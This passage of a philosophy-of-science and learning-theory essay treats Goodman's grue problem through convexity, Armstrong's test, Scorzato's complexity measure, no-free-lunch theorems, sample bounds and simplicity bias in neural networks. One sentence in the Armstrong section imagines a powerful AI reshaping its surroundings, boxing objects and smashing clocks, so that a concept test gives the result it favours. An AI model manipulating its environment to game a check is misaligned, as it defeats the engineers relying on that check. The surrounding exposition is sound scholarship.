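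A rough version has two axes, the wavelength of the light a stone mainly reflects and the year when someone first examines it. Blue runs from 450 to 500 nanometres, green runs from 500 to 565, and $t$ is the start of 2030. A stone at 510 nanometres examined in 2020 is grue, and so is one at 460 examined in 2040. A stone at 490 nanometres examined in 2028 lies two-fifths of the way from the first to the second, but it isn't grue, because it is blue and examined before $t$. The grue region is therefore not convex. The green region is convex, because it is a single band of wavelengths stretching across all the years.

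Someone could choose different axes. If we replace wavelength with a scale on which green and blue swap places in 2030, "grue" becomes the straight band and "green" the broken one. Gärdenfors therefore needs a reason to start from wavelength. He took his axes largely from perception, so his account, like Quine's, relies on the similarities we perceive.

Scorzato argues that even with the right axes, convexity is both too strict and too weak a requirement. Physicists rely on concepts such as the wave function of a quark, which nobody can measure, so any choice of distance for them would be arbitrary. And someone who uses only convex properties can still state a crude general law with a long list of exceptions, which may fit all the data but nobody would want to project.

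### A planet where diamonds are grue

Armstrong asked whether "grue" might be a good word somewhere else. He used a version of the concept in which an object changes colour from time to time, and imagined a planet called Chiron Beta Prime. Several small green suns are always in its sky, while a large blue sun rises and sets. Emeralds there look green at all hours and sapphires look blue. Diamonds look green until the blue sun rises and then look blue. The inhabitants call such things grue, an everyday word for what we would call white. They would find "bleen" ridiculous, though it is an ordinary word on another planet where the large sun is green and the small ones are blue.

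Armstrong's explanation is that we can learn about an object's colour and about the time separately. On earth, we can look at a stone in a lit basement without knowing the hour, or look at a clock without seeing the stone. But we can almost never tell that something is currently grue without knowing both. People on Chiron Beta Prime can, because they know that diamonds are grue and can pick out a grue stone by testing its hardness in the dark.

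This resembles Swinburne's rule about qualitative predicates, but Armstrong makes the answer depend on what evidence a particular world provides. He applies the same thought to energy, which is defined as a strange sum of terms for height, speed, temperature, composition and mass. Physicists use it constantly because it works in our universe. He says that if the term for height used the inverse cube of the distance from the centre of the earth, the sum would be useless unless space had five dimensions. The example is a reason not to dismiss a concept just because its definition looks like a jumble.

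The test has trouble with concepts that do concern a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* mentions "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which appears in good hypotheses in cosmology. Armstrong points out a different weakness. A demented person or a powerful AI could shut everything in boxes, smash the clocks and install bleen detectors everywhere. It would then be easy to learn that something is bleen and hard to learn its colour, so "bleen" would pass the test and "green" would fail. An engineer who relied on the test to keep concepts like "bleen" out of a program would have to stop the program from changing its surroundings in this way.

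### Simplicity and what instruments can measure

Many people would say that "green" is just simpler. Scorzato agrees in the end, but he first shows that counting symbols or hypotheses can't establish it. Write each law of a theory as an expression that equals zero, so that the theory becomes $f_1=0, f_2=0, \ldots, f_n=0$. Then define

$$\Xi=f_1^2+f_2^2+\cdots+f_n^2.$$

For real numbers, $\Xi=0$ exactly when every law holds, so the whole theory can be written as a single hypothesis three symbols long. A theory on which all emeralds are grue can be shortened in the same way. Scorzato argues that this method also defeats attempts to count the kinds of entity in a theory or its ad hoc assumptions.

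His solution is to require that a theory list the quantities it treats as directly measurable, and how precisely. A single direct measurement gives a value and a convex range of error, such as 20 ± 1 °C. No thermometer gives "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Two formulations of a theory are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and their measurable quantities correspond, with the same precision. The epistemic complexity of a theory $M$ is then the length of its assumptions $P$ in the shortest equivalent formulation:

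$$C(M)=\min_{M'\equiv M}\text{length}\,[P(M')]$$

The formula $\Xi=0$ usually drops out, because nobody can measure $\Xi$ directly with the required precision.

Suppose someone first examines an emerald within a minute of $t$, using a clock that could be off by a minute. The colour reading is green, with a small margin of error. This reading is one compact range in terms of green and blue, but it splits in two in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is either grue and examined before $t$ or bleen and examined after it. A detector that reported grueness directly would have to be less precise or measure some new quantity in addition to ordinary colour. The first option makes the theory less accurate and the second makes it longer. Scorzato prefers a theory that is either more accurate or simpler than its rival and no worse in the other respect, and therefore prefers the theory that uses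 "green".

Grue also poses a more mundane problem. If someone finds a green emerald in a drawer long after $t$, with no record of when it was first examined, they can see that it is green but cannot tell whether it is grue.

He extends the point to history with a joke theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its believers must assume that ordinary people lie less than 1% of the time but that people who claim to have lived in Bielefeld always lie. They could hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived there, and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But using that word throughout science would require every survey, whatever its subject, to ask whether respondents had lived in Bielefeld, and existing surveys did not ask this.

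Scorzato claims that his rule describes the choices scientists agree on, and that nobody has published a counterexample. He doesn't claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true. The weak point is the minimum in his formula, because nobody can search every equivalent formulation in every language. In practice he judges complexity in ordinary scientific language, on the grounds that a radical rewrite probably wouldn't be much shorter. That may be true, but his method then relies partly on the existing vocabulary, as entrenchment did.

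### An odd emerald and a one-cent payment

People can reject "grue" without these accounts, so the accounts are more useful if they also help us choose between rules that sensible people might hold.

Emeralds are green beryl. The green usually comes from traces of chromium, but vanadium can produce it too. American jewellers began to accept vanadium-coloured stones as emeralds in the 1960s, while many in Europe did not. Suppose chromium colours every stone in a labelled collection of emeralds. "Green beryl" and "beryl that chromium has turned green" both fit the collection, but only the first includes a new stone coloured by vanadium.

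Harassment is an example of a social category. Suppose a company has labelled a thousand reports as harassment or not, and all the cases of harassment involve phone calls, letters or following someone home. In a new report, a man whose former partner has blocked his number sends her one cent by bank transfer forty times a day, with a message in each payment reference. The rule behind the labels could be "repeated unwanted contact", which covers the transfers, or "repeated unwanted calls, letters or following", which does not.

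| Account | Vanadium-coloured beryl | One-cent transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Probably an emerald, since people have predicted far more with "green" than with "contains chromium" | No verdict, since "contact", "call" and "letter" all have long records |
| Innate similarity | An emerald, because it looks like the others | Unclear: the messages resemble threatening letters and the payments resemble other payments |
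| Shared microstructure | Beryl, but aquamarine is beryl too | No verdict, because harassing acts have no common microstructure |
| Lewis's naturalness | Perhaps not an emerald, since "contains chromium" is closer to physics than "looks green" | A verdict in principle, but nobody could work it out |
| Convex regions | An emerald, if the axes describe colour | Harassment if the axes are frequency and distress, unclear if one axis is the means of contact |
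| Armstrong's test | No verdict, because neither rule requires a clock | No verdict, for the same reason |
| Scorzato's complexity | No verdict on the word, since instruments can test for either property | A verdict on which rule better predicts distress |

The accounts that do classify the stone classify it differently. The similarity account uses how it looks, and Lewis's ranking plausibly uses what it contains. A jeweller and a geochemist could each have good reasons to prefer one of these classifications.

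Tests that look for dates are especially unreliable for social categories, because people change these categories on particular dates. In England, "legally an adult" covered people aged 21 and over until 1 January 1970, when the age of majority fell to 18. This predicate follows a pattern similar to grue's, yet banks and courts had to project it correctly.

Knowing what the label is for helps much more with the transfers. The forty payments clearly count if the company wants to protect people from someone they have tried to get away from, but not if it is deciding which phone numbers to block. Goodman came to speak of "relevant" kinds, and Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, takes up his view that kinds are relevant for one purpose or another. But the thousand reports may fit both purposes equally well, so the company would have to state its purpose.

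### Predicting well and being what someone meant

A predicate can be excellent for prediction without being what anyone meant. Suppose the company finds that messages sent after midnight are the ones most likely to lead to complaints. "Sent after midnight" may be a convex region on a clock face, easy to measure and useful for predicting next month's complaints. It is still not what anybody means by "harassment", and a polite message from a colleague in another time zone would show the difference. (Neural networks also find predictive features that people cannot see at all.)

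People can also use a word for a category that predicts badly, as someone who carefully defines "grue" does. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was "fish oil" under a law that required inspection of fish oil. A naturalist testified that whales are not fish. His classification was better for predicting anatomy, since whales have lungs and suckle their young, but the jury decided that the law covered whale oil. The jury was not necessarily wrong about biology, because the case depended on what legislators and merchants meant by "fish oil".

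Scientists often revise how they apply a word so that it supports better predictions. Khalidi, a philosopher of science, discusses how naturalists revise their categories to fit what they discover. They introduced "vertebrate" for animals with a spinal column and later tied it to common descent. The animals that the earliest users labelled fit two possible meanings of the word. Those users may have meant "has a spine", in which case the revision changed the meaning, or "whatever important group these animals belong to", in which case naturalists discovered what the word had meant all along.

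Most of the accounts, including entrenchment, Armstrong's test and Scorzato's complexity, concern only prediction and don't explain what Jones meant by "plus". Quine's innate sense of similarity gives some indirect help, because a teacher and a child who share it will tend to extend "dog" in the same way. Only Lewis gives a single answer for both prediction and meaning, and it works best where people want their words to match divisions in nature. Someone who points at a ring and says "gold" probably does want that, and would withdraw the word on learning that the ring is brass. We have much less reason to think that the people who wrote a harassment policy meant whichever rule has the shortest definition in physics.

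Consent illustrates the difference between the two questions. Suppose patients in 1975 signed a form that allowed a hospital to use their blood samples for "medical research", and the hospital now wants to sequence their whole genomes. It could survey a few hundred of the patients and predict quite accurately how many of the rest would object. The survey would be a good reason to sequence some samples and not others, but it would not establish what the patients agreed to in 1975, when none of them had thought about genome sequencing.

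## Why a learner needs assumptions beyond its examples

Philosophers who ask why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not are looking for a reason, beyond the emeralds already examined, to favour "green". Mathematicians who study learning from examples have proved that every learner needs some assumption beyond its examples. They have also worked out how many examples are enough under a particular assumption.

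### Eight kinds of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the basic result with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes $2^3=8$ kinds. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N). Suppose a learner has tried five kinds, found all of them tasty, and now has to predict the other three. There are $2^3=8$ ways those three could turn out, all consistent with the five labels.

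One learner expects more of the same and predicts TTT. Another expects its luck to turn and predicts NNN.

| Truth about the three untried kinds | Correct predictions from TTT | Correct predictions from NNN |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 0 |
| TTN | 2 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 1 | 2 |
| NNT | 1 | 2 |
| NNN | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other prediction also averages 1.5 out of 3. If two predictions disagree on some untried kinds, we can swap T and N for only those kinds in every row. This gives the same eight rows in a different order, and the second prediction scores in each altered row what the first scored in the original. The two predictions therefore get the same eight scores and the same average. Each swap produces a different rule that still fits everything the learner has tasted, whereas swapping T and N for all eight kinds would only rename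 the labels, like writing "chien" for "dog".

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general versions of this result, now called no-free-lunch theorems. If every way of labelling the cases is equally probable, any learner will on average get half of the unseen cases right. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Engineers often choose between algorithms by testing them on held-out examples, a method called cross-validation. On Wolpert's view, they would be equally justified in choosing the algorithm that did worst.

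The weak point is the assumption that all the labellings are equally probable. Under that assumption, a separate coin toss decides whether each untried kind of oatmeal is tasty, so the tried kinds contain no information about the others, as with Sober's balls from an evenly mixed source. Critics replied that learning is impossible in such a world by definition. Wolpert answered that anyone who believes in a distribution more favourable to learning has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that Wolpert has to justify his own distribution too, and hasn't. This seems right, because not knowing whether a hot, bright, smelly bowl is tasty is no reason to think its taste is independent of every other bowl's.

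They defend a weaker claim that involves no probabilities. Any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In the last row of the table, for example, the learner that predicts TTT gets everything wrong and its rival gets everything right.

### How many examples are enough

A learner can do better by considering fewer rules. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant worked out how much this helps. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that anyone interested in induction should study the result.

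Suppose that some source supplies cases at random, each independently of the others and with its correct label. The learner has a hypothesis class $H$ that contains the correct rule, and it picks any rule in $H$ that fits all $m$ examples. It will tolerate an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on new cases from the same source, and a probability $\delta$ of ending up with something worse. It has enough examples if

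$$m\ge\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof is short.

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases from the source.
2. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, and all $m$ right with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$.
3. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
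4. When $m$ satisfies the formula, this is at most $\delta$.

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, a class of $2^{20}$ rules needs 370 examples. Doubling the size of the class adds only about 14 more.

The result is very different if the learner considers every possible rule. There are 1,048,576 inputs of 20 bits, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ rules for labelling them, and the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, which is more than the number of inputs. The formula gives a number that is always enough, which here is more than the learner needs. But some rule that fits the examples is wrong about every input the learner hasn't seen, so the learner still has to see 95% of all inputs to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. If all inputs are equally likely, that takes about 3.1 million random draws, many of them repeats. By then the learner has memorised the labels of nearly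 all inputs and hardly needs to generalise.

The formula depends on how many rules are in the class, not on what they are. A class of $2^{20}$ bizarre rules also needs 370 examples, provided the learner chose the class beforehand and the correct rule is in it. Aaronson thinks the theorem comes surprisingly close to justifying Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, because every rule in a small class can have a short name. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes only that the justification is relative to the class, and that every class is no good in some situations.

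A class can also contain both "green" and "grue". If the source supplies only emeralds examined before $t$, neither rule makes an error on them, and the theorem correctly counts both as good. The theorem does not apply to an emerald first examined after $t$, because that emerald does not come from the source.

Some infinite classes are learnable too. A class shatters a set of cases if it contains a rule for every way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. There are infinitely many rules of the form "green until some date, then blue", but none of them makes an earlier emerald blue and a later one green, so the VC dimension of this class is 1. A random sample of emeralds from all dates would let a learner estimate the date of the change, if there was one. When the VC dimension is infinite, however, for some sources no finite number of examples is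 enough.

A learner with enough examples may still be unable to find a rule that fits them. Aaronson discusses cryptographic functions in which a short secret key determines every output, but the outputs look random to anyone without the key. A modest number of examples may rule out every key that predicts poorly, but finding one of the remaining keys would mean breaking the code.

### When a teacher chooses the examples

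Random examples may repeat what the learner already knows, and a teacher can choose better ones. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how many a teacher needs. Let $\mathcal{T}(f)$ contain every list of labelled examples that fits the rule $f$ and no other rule in $H$. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest such list for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

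$$\mathrm{TD}(H)=\max_{f\in H}\ \min_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}(f)}|\tau|$$

The teaching dimension of Armstrong's four rules about pairs of digits is 2. The teacher has to label both a picture of a zero above a one and a picture of a one above a zero, because labelling only one of them leaves two rules that fit the label.

A few extra rules can make teaching much harder. Suppose the teacher wants to convey "every emerald is green", and that for each emerald the class also contains the rule "every emerald is green except this one". If the teacher leaves out any emerald, the rule that makes it the exception still fits the labels, so the teacher has to label every emerald. The same happens with any target rule if the class contains every variant that differs from it on exactly one case.

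With 1,048,576 emeralds, this class has only 1,048,577 rules and a VC dimension of 1. By Valiant's formula, 370 random examples are enough for an error rate of 5%. The teacher needs far more examples because it has to convey the rule exactly, even though a rule with one exception among a million emeralds is almost perfectly accurate. Such a rule may still be a poor one if the exception is the case that matters.

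Goldman and Kearns also show that removing one rule can make teaching easy. Without "every emerald is green", a teacher can convey each of the other rules with just one example, its exception.

Some models of teaching require a teacher's examples to work for any learner that picks a rule fitting them, partly to stop teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) describes a more cooperative arrangement in which one example can teach a rule that would otherwise need more. Roughly, the teacher chooses examples so that no two rules each fit the examples meant for the other. In the emerald class, the teacher can show the exception if there is one and any green emerald if there isn't. A learner who knows this can see one green emerald and conclude that they are all green. That conclusion relies on an assumption about the teacher, because a million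 other rules also fit the label.

### When the new cases come from somewhere else

Aaronson considers the same-source assumption the most serious drawback of Valiant's theorem. The assumption fits a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not a physicist who predicts a kind of phenomenon nobody has observed.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limit how much worse a rule can do when the source changes. Write $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h)$ for the error rates of a rule $h$ on cases from the two sources. Then

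$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h)\le\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+D+\lambda.$$

Two rules in $H$ may disagree more often on one source than on the other. $D$ is the largest such difference between the old source and the new one, over all pairs of rules in $H$. $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of error rates on the two sources for any single rule in $H$.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the rule that has this smallest total.

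1. On the new source, the error rate of $h$ is at most that of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most $D$ higher than on the old source.
3. On the old source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h^*)$ of the time.
4. Adding these up gives the bound, since the two error rates of $h^*$ make up $\lambda$.

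Suppose $H$ contains just two of the rules for photographs, Animal ("shows a cow") and Pasture ("shows a large animal on grass"). In the old photographs, every cow stands on grass and no other large animal does, so the two rules always agree. But 40% of the new photographs show either a cow off grass or another large animal on grass. If Animal gives the correct label for every photograph, old and new, then $D$ is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 0. A rule with no errors on the old photographs can therefore be wrong about at most 40% of the new ones. Pasture reaches that limit, while Animal makes no errors.

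The bound is the same for both rules, so it doesn't help choose between them. If the people who wrote the labels had meant Pasture, the old labels, $D$ and $\lambda$ would be unchanged, but Animal would be the rule with the 40% error rate.

One can estimate $D$ from unlabelled photographs, but $\lambda$ depends on the new labels. Ben-David and colleagues note that when $\lambda$ is large, no rule in the class does well on both sources, so training on the old one is unlikely to produce a rule that works on the new one. This happens with the English age of majority if the class contains only fixed age limits, because no single limit was correct both before and after 1970. Adding rules whose limit changes on that date reduces $\lambda$ to zero but increases $D$, because the new rules can agree with the old ones about everyone before 1970 and disagree about 19-year-olds afterwards.

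### Simplicity and the choice of language

Instead of excluding rules, a learner can consider all of them and give more weight to simple ones. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that prints it. In the notation of Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*,

$$K_U(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p):U(p)=x\},$$

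where $U$ is a universal programming language, meaning one in which people can write any program, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. Ray Solomonoff built a prior on the same idea. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so every additional bit halves it.

The length depends on the language, but only up to a point. By the invariance theorem, any two universal languages $P$ and $Q$ have a constant $c$ such that

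$$|K_P(x)-K_Q(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every }x.$$

This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for one language in the other and put it in front of any program. The interpreter is the same length however long the program is.

The constant makes little difference for very long strings, but it can determine which rule is more probable for emeralds. Suppose the shortest program for "green" in $P$ takes 10 bits and the shortest for "grue" takes 40. In $Q$, the program "1" gives the rule "grue", and any program that begins with "0" runs the rest of itself in $P$. $Q$ is universal because it can run everything $P$ can, using programs one bit longer. The constant $c$ is 39, the number of bits that "grue" saves in $Q$. With Solomonoff's weights, "green" is about a billion times as probable as "grue" in $P$, while "grue" is 1,024 times as probable as "green" in $Q$. Examining more green emeralds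 before $t$ changes neither ratio.

A version of the sample bound makes the difference visible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, use one in which each rule $h$ pays for its own length. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new cases from the same source exceeds its error rate on $n$ examples by at most

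$$\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here are the results for 1,000 green emeralds and $\delta=0.01$:

| Rule | Length in $P$ | Error limit in $P$ | Length in $Q$ | Error limit in $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 bits | 7.6% | 11 bits | 7.8% |
| Grue | 40 bits | 12.7% | 1 bit | 5.1% |

The two languages do not contradict each other, because the limits apply to emeralds from the same source as the 1,000, and both rules are correct about all of those. A person who always prefers the rule with the lower limit will project "green" in one language and "grue" in the other.

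Aaronson offers a reason not to worry too much about the choice of vocabulary. Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or other resources problems require, is mostly about how these requirements grow as problems get larger. Replacing "green" with "grue" might make descriptions ten times longer, or add a fixed number of bits, but it does not turn polynomial growth into exponential growth. He therefore calls grue a "small-$n$ effect", which matters less as problems get more complicated. He makes an exception for languages that differ in expressive power. For example, Newton's mechanics could look as unwieldy as the old astronomy of circles upon circles to someone who has never learned about differential equations.

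In Valiant's setting, this is a good answer. By the formula, allowing descriptions to be 39 bits longer requires at most about 541 more examples at an error rate of 5%, which is few for a problem that needs millions. But those examples have to come from the same source as the cases the learner will face. If they all date from before $t$, another 541 are as useless as the first thousand. Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could affect predictions about emeralds, but thinks "green" fits the world more because of how the world is than because of language.

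Hutter considers Solomonoff's theory a promising solution to the whole problem of induction, and thinks it can overcome grue, among other difficulties. But he also says that the most important open problem in the area, and probably the hardest, is to identify which universal machines are "natural". For grue, this looks like Goodman's original problem, but about programming languages instead of predicates.

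### Are real labels compressible?

We might still have evidence about what kind of rule tends to be correct. Goldblum and colleagues point out that labels chosen by coin tosses almost never have a short description. For 1,000 such labels, the probability that some program of at most 900 bits prints them is at most $2^{-99}$. If real labels do have descriptions much shorter than the labels themselves, the no-free-lunch theorems' assumption of coin-toss labels does not hold in our world.

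They tested this by using neural networks to compress labels. They trained a network, compressed it, and encoded the labels using its predicted probabilities, so that a label the network confidently predicted took very few bits. They then counted the bits for the network, the encoded labels and the code needed to unpack everything. For most of the data tables they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. They also argue that neural networks are biased towards simple rules, and conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models.

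The evidence against coin-toss labels is convincing for data like these, though people tend to collect data in which they already expect a pattern. It is much less useful for choosing between two simple rules. In $P$, "green" reduces 1,000 colour labels to 10 bits and "grue" reduces them to 40, both enormous reductions. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between a learner that does badly on a whole problem and a trained model that fails on unusual test cases. Their experiments concern the former. They also warn that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, may be unable to compute a rule even if the rule has a short description, because transformers do only a limited amount of computation on each input.

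### Guarantees relative to a hypothesis class

Even if every rule needs some assumption behind it, not all ways of learning are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the no-free-lunch theorems concern learners whose only input is data, whereas many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class. One of these methods is to pick the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on $n$ random examples. Its expected error rate on new cases from the same source exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

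$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{2n}}.$$

For $2^{20}$ rules and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, picking the rule with the *most* errors, gets equally close to the worst rule in the class. Anyone who has chosen a class therefore has a good reason to prefer the first method. The same reasoning favours cross-validation over its opposite.

This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because a rule nearly as good as the best in the class still predicts poorly if the best one does. If coin tosses determined the labels of all 1,048,576 of the 20-bit inputs, the best of $2^{20}$ rules chosen before the tosses would, on average, be wrong about more than 49% of the inputs.

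Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have justified the choice of hypothesis class. That choice usually rests on an earlier conclusion from experience, which had its own assumptions, and tracing these back soon leads beyond machine learning to the old question of how experience can justify any prediction. Their defence still improves on Wolpert's verdict because it distinguishes a method that uses its assumptions well from one that does not. But it works best when someone has stated the assumptions, and they acknowledge that for deep neural networks it is contentious where the method ends and the hypothesis class begins. An engineer who trains such a network usually chooses a design and a training procedure without writing down which rules the network should be more likely to learn.

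## Which of the fitting rules neural networks learn

Researchers have had to train neural networks and examine the results to find out which rules they tend to learn. A network may be able to compute only a small set of rules, in which case Valiant's formula would explain why it does well on new cases from the same source as its training data.

### Networks can learn the bad rules too

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels in standard collections of photographs with random ones and trained ordinary networks on the result. The networks still learned to reproduce these labels. Random labels contain no pattern, so the networks could do no better than chance on new photographs. The same kind of network classifies new photographs well when trained on the correct labels. Its hypothesis class is the same in both cases, so the size of that class cannot explain the difference.

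Tom Goldstein and colleagues found bad rules that fit correct labels by changing the training objective to reward networks for doing poorly on a second set of examples (described in Belrose and Pope, 2024, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*). These networks got nearly every training label right but scored below 53% on a held-out test where guessing would score 50%. A network trained the ordinary way scored 98.5%. The bad networks' parameters were usually quite close to the good network's, so ordinary training comes near many bad rules without ending at them.

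Choosing the smallest network that fits the data does not help either. In the experiments in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that did best on new cases had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data.

### A preference for simple functions

In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues proposed that networks do well because most settings of their parameters compute simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a problem small enough to measure. Each input is seven bits long, so there are 128 inputs. A rule is a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each input, so there are $2^{128}$ rules, or about $3\times10^{38}$.

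They measured the preference in two steps.

1. They drew the parameters of an untrained network at random and recorded which rule it computed. After 100 million draws, the share that gave a rule $f$ was an estimate of its prior probability $P(f)$.
2. They measured the complexity $K(f)$ of each rule by how far a compression method could shorten its string.

The more complex a rule was, the less often it appeared. Its probability stayed below a limit that fell exponentially with complexity:

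$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. However, the number of rules with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each one has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the growth and the decline cancel out, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a rule of any complexity. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

A rough calculation shows why the strength of the preference matters. Suppose there are $2^K$ rules for each complexity $K$ from 1 to 127, and each rule has weight $2^{-\alpha K}$. The correct rule has complexity 20, and the learner has seen the labels of 64 inputs. A rule unrelated to the correct one fits all 64 by chance with probability $2^{-64}$.

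| $\alpha$ | Weight of the correct rule | Expected weight of rules that fit by luck | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2^{-20}$ | about $2^{-57}$ | 140 billion to 1 for the correct rule |
| 1/2 | $2^{-10}$ | about 2.4 | 2,500 to 1 against it |
| 0 | 1 | about $2^{64}$ | $2^{64}$ to 1 against it |

In the middle row, each simple rule still has far more weight than each complex one, but there are so many complex rules that the learner almost certainly picks one of them. (The calculation leaves out rules that differ from the correct one on only a few inputs, which are a more likely source of error when $\alpha$ is 1.)

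Earlier studies found that networks preferred simple rules and did well on new cases, but some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the preference. In one type of network, drawing the initial parameters from a wider range weakens the preference by making complex rules more common. They trained networks with a narrow and a wide range until each got all 64 training labels right, and then tested them on the other 64 inputs. When the correct rule was simple, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse. They typically learned something more complex than the correct rule, while the others typically learned something simpler. When the correct rule was very complex, both did badly. Even with the weaker preference, the simplest rules were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average rule.

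This is good evidence that the preference helps cause the success, at least in small networks. Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern with handwritten digits and small photographs, but there they had to use a different measure of complexity and could not do the full calculation. Training also made less difference than one might expect. Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a few examples at a time, learned each rule about as often as one would get it by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the networks that fit.

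It is less clear what "simple" means here. Belrose, who was studying the question at the time, said she would be shocked if networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard and colleagues approximated Kolmogorov complexity with a compression method whose result depends on the order of the 128 inputs, so shuffling them could make the same rule look much more complicated. They report that other measures gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on this particular one. But there is still a problem like the one in Solomonoff's theory, where the simplicity of a rule depends on the language used to describe it. Which rules a network learns easily depends on its design, and an engineer can change them by changing the design.

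Even a strong preference for simplicity may favour the wrong rule. "Large animal on grass" might well be simpler for a network than "cow", since a patch of green is easier to detect than an animal that can be seen from any angle. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that vision is a hard problem, since it took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial solution is probably a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. It suggests training a deliberately weak network first. If that network does well, the data may contain a shortcut. This test seems useful, though a weak network might also do well because the problem is easy.

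### Exact rules and near misses

A network can also learn only an approximation of the right rule. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, studied this with artificial languages. In one, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Others contain correctly matched brackets, or a tiny fragment of English about dogs that chase dogs. For each language, they had a small network that predicted the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities, and they started training from it to see whether it would stay perfect.

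Engineers often add a penalty to the training objective to discourage a network from memorising its examples. The two usual penalties, $L_1$ and $L_2$, add up the sizes of the parameters or their squares. Abudy and colleagues compared them with a penalty on description length, which makes the objective

$$|H|+|D:H|.$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the network, and the second is the number needed to encode the data using the network's predictions. A parameter of 0.02234 takes more bits to describe than one of 1/10, because as a fraction it is 1117/50,000. The usual penalties favour 0.02234 because it is smaller, but a network can store a lot of memorised detail in digits like these.

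A search procedure then repeatedly changed the networks at random and kept the versions that scored better on the objective. The table gives the percentage by which the final network's prediction error on test strings exceeded the lowest possible value.

| Language | Description length | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
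| Fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Without the description-length penalty, the networks fit the training strings better than the perfect network did and the test strings worse. A finite sample always has accidental patterns, and the objective rewarded the networks for learning them. The description-length penalty mostly prevented this, but for two kinds of bracket it replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with a slightly inaccurate one of 327.

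The results are less dramatic for gradient descent, the method engineers use in practice. On one kind of bracket, the starting network was 0.8% above the optimum. Training without a penalty took it to 1.0%, $L_1$ to 5.0% and $L_2$ to 4.4%. Abudy and colleagues tried only one strength for the two penalties, so weaker penalties might have done less harm. They could not use gradient descent with description length, because the number of bits in a fraction does not change smoothly. The test scores can also hide large mistakes, because the test weights each string by its probability. In the language of a's and b's, fewer than one string in a thousand has more than 20 a's, so a network could stop counting correctly after 20 and its score would barely change, provided it still gave the right symbol a reasonable chance.

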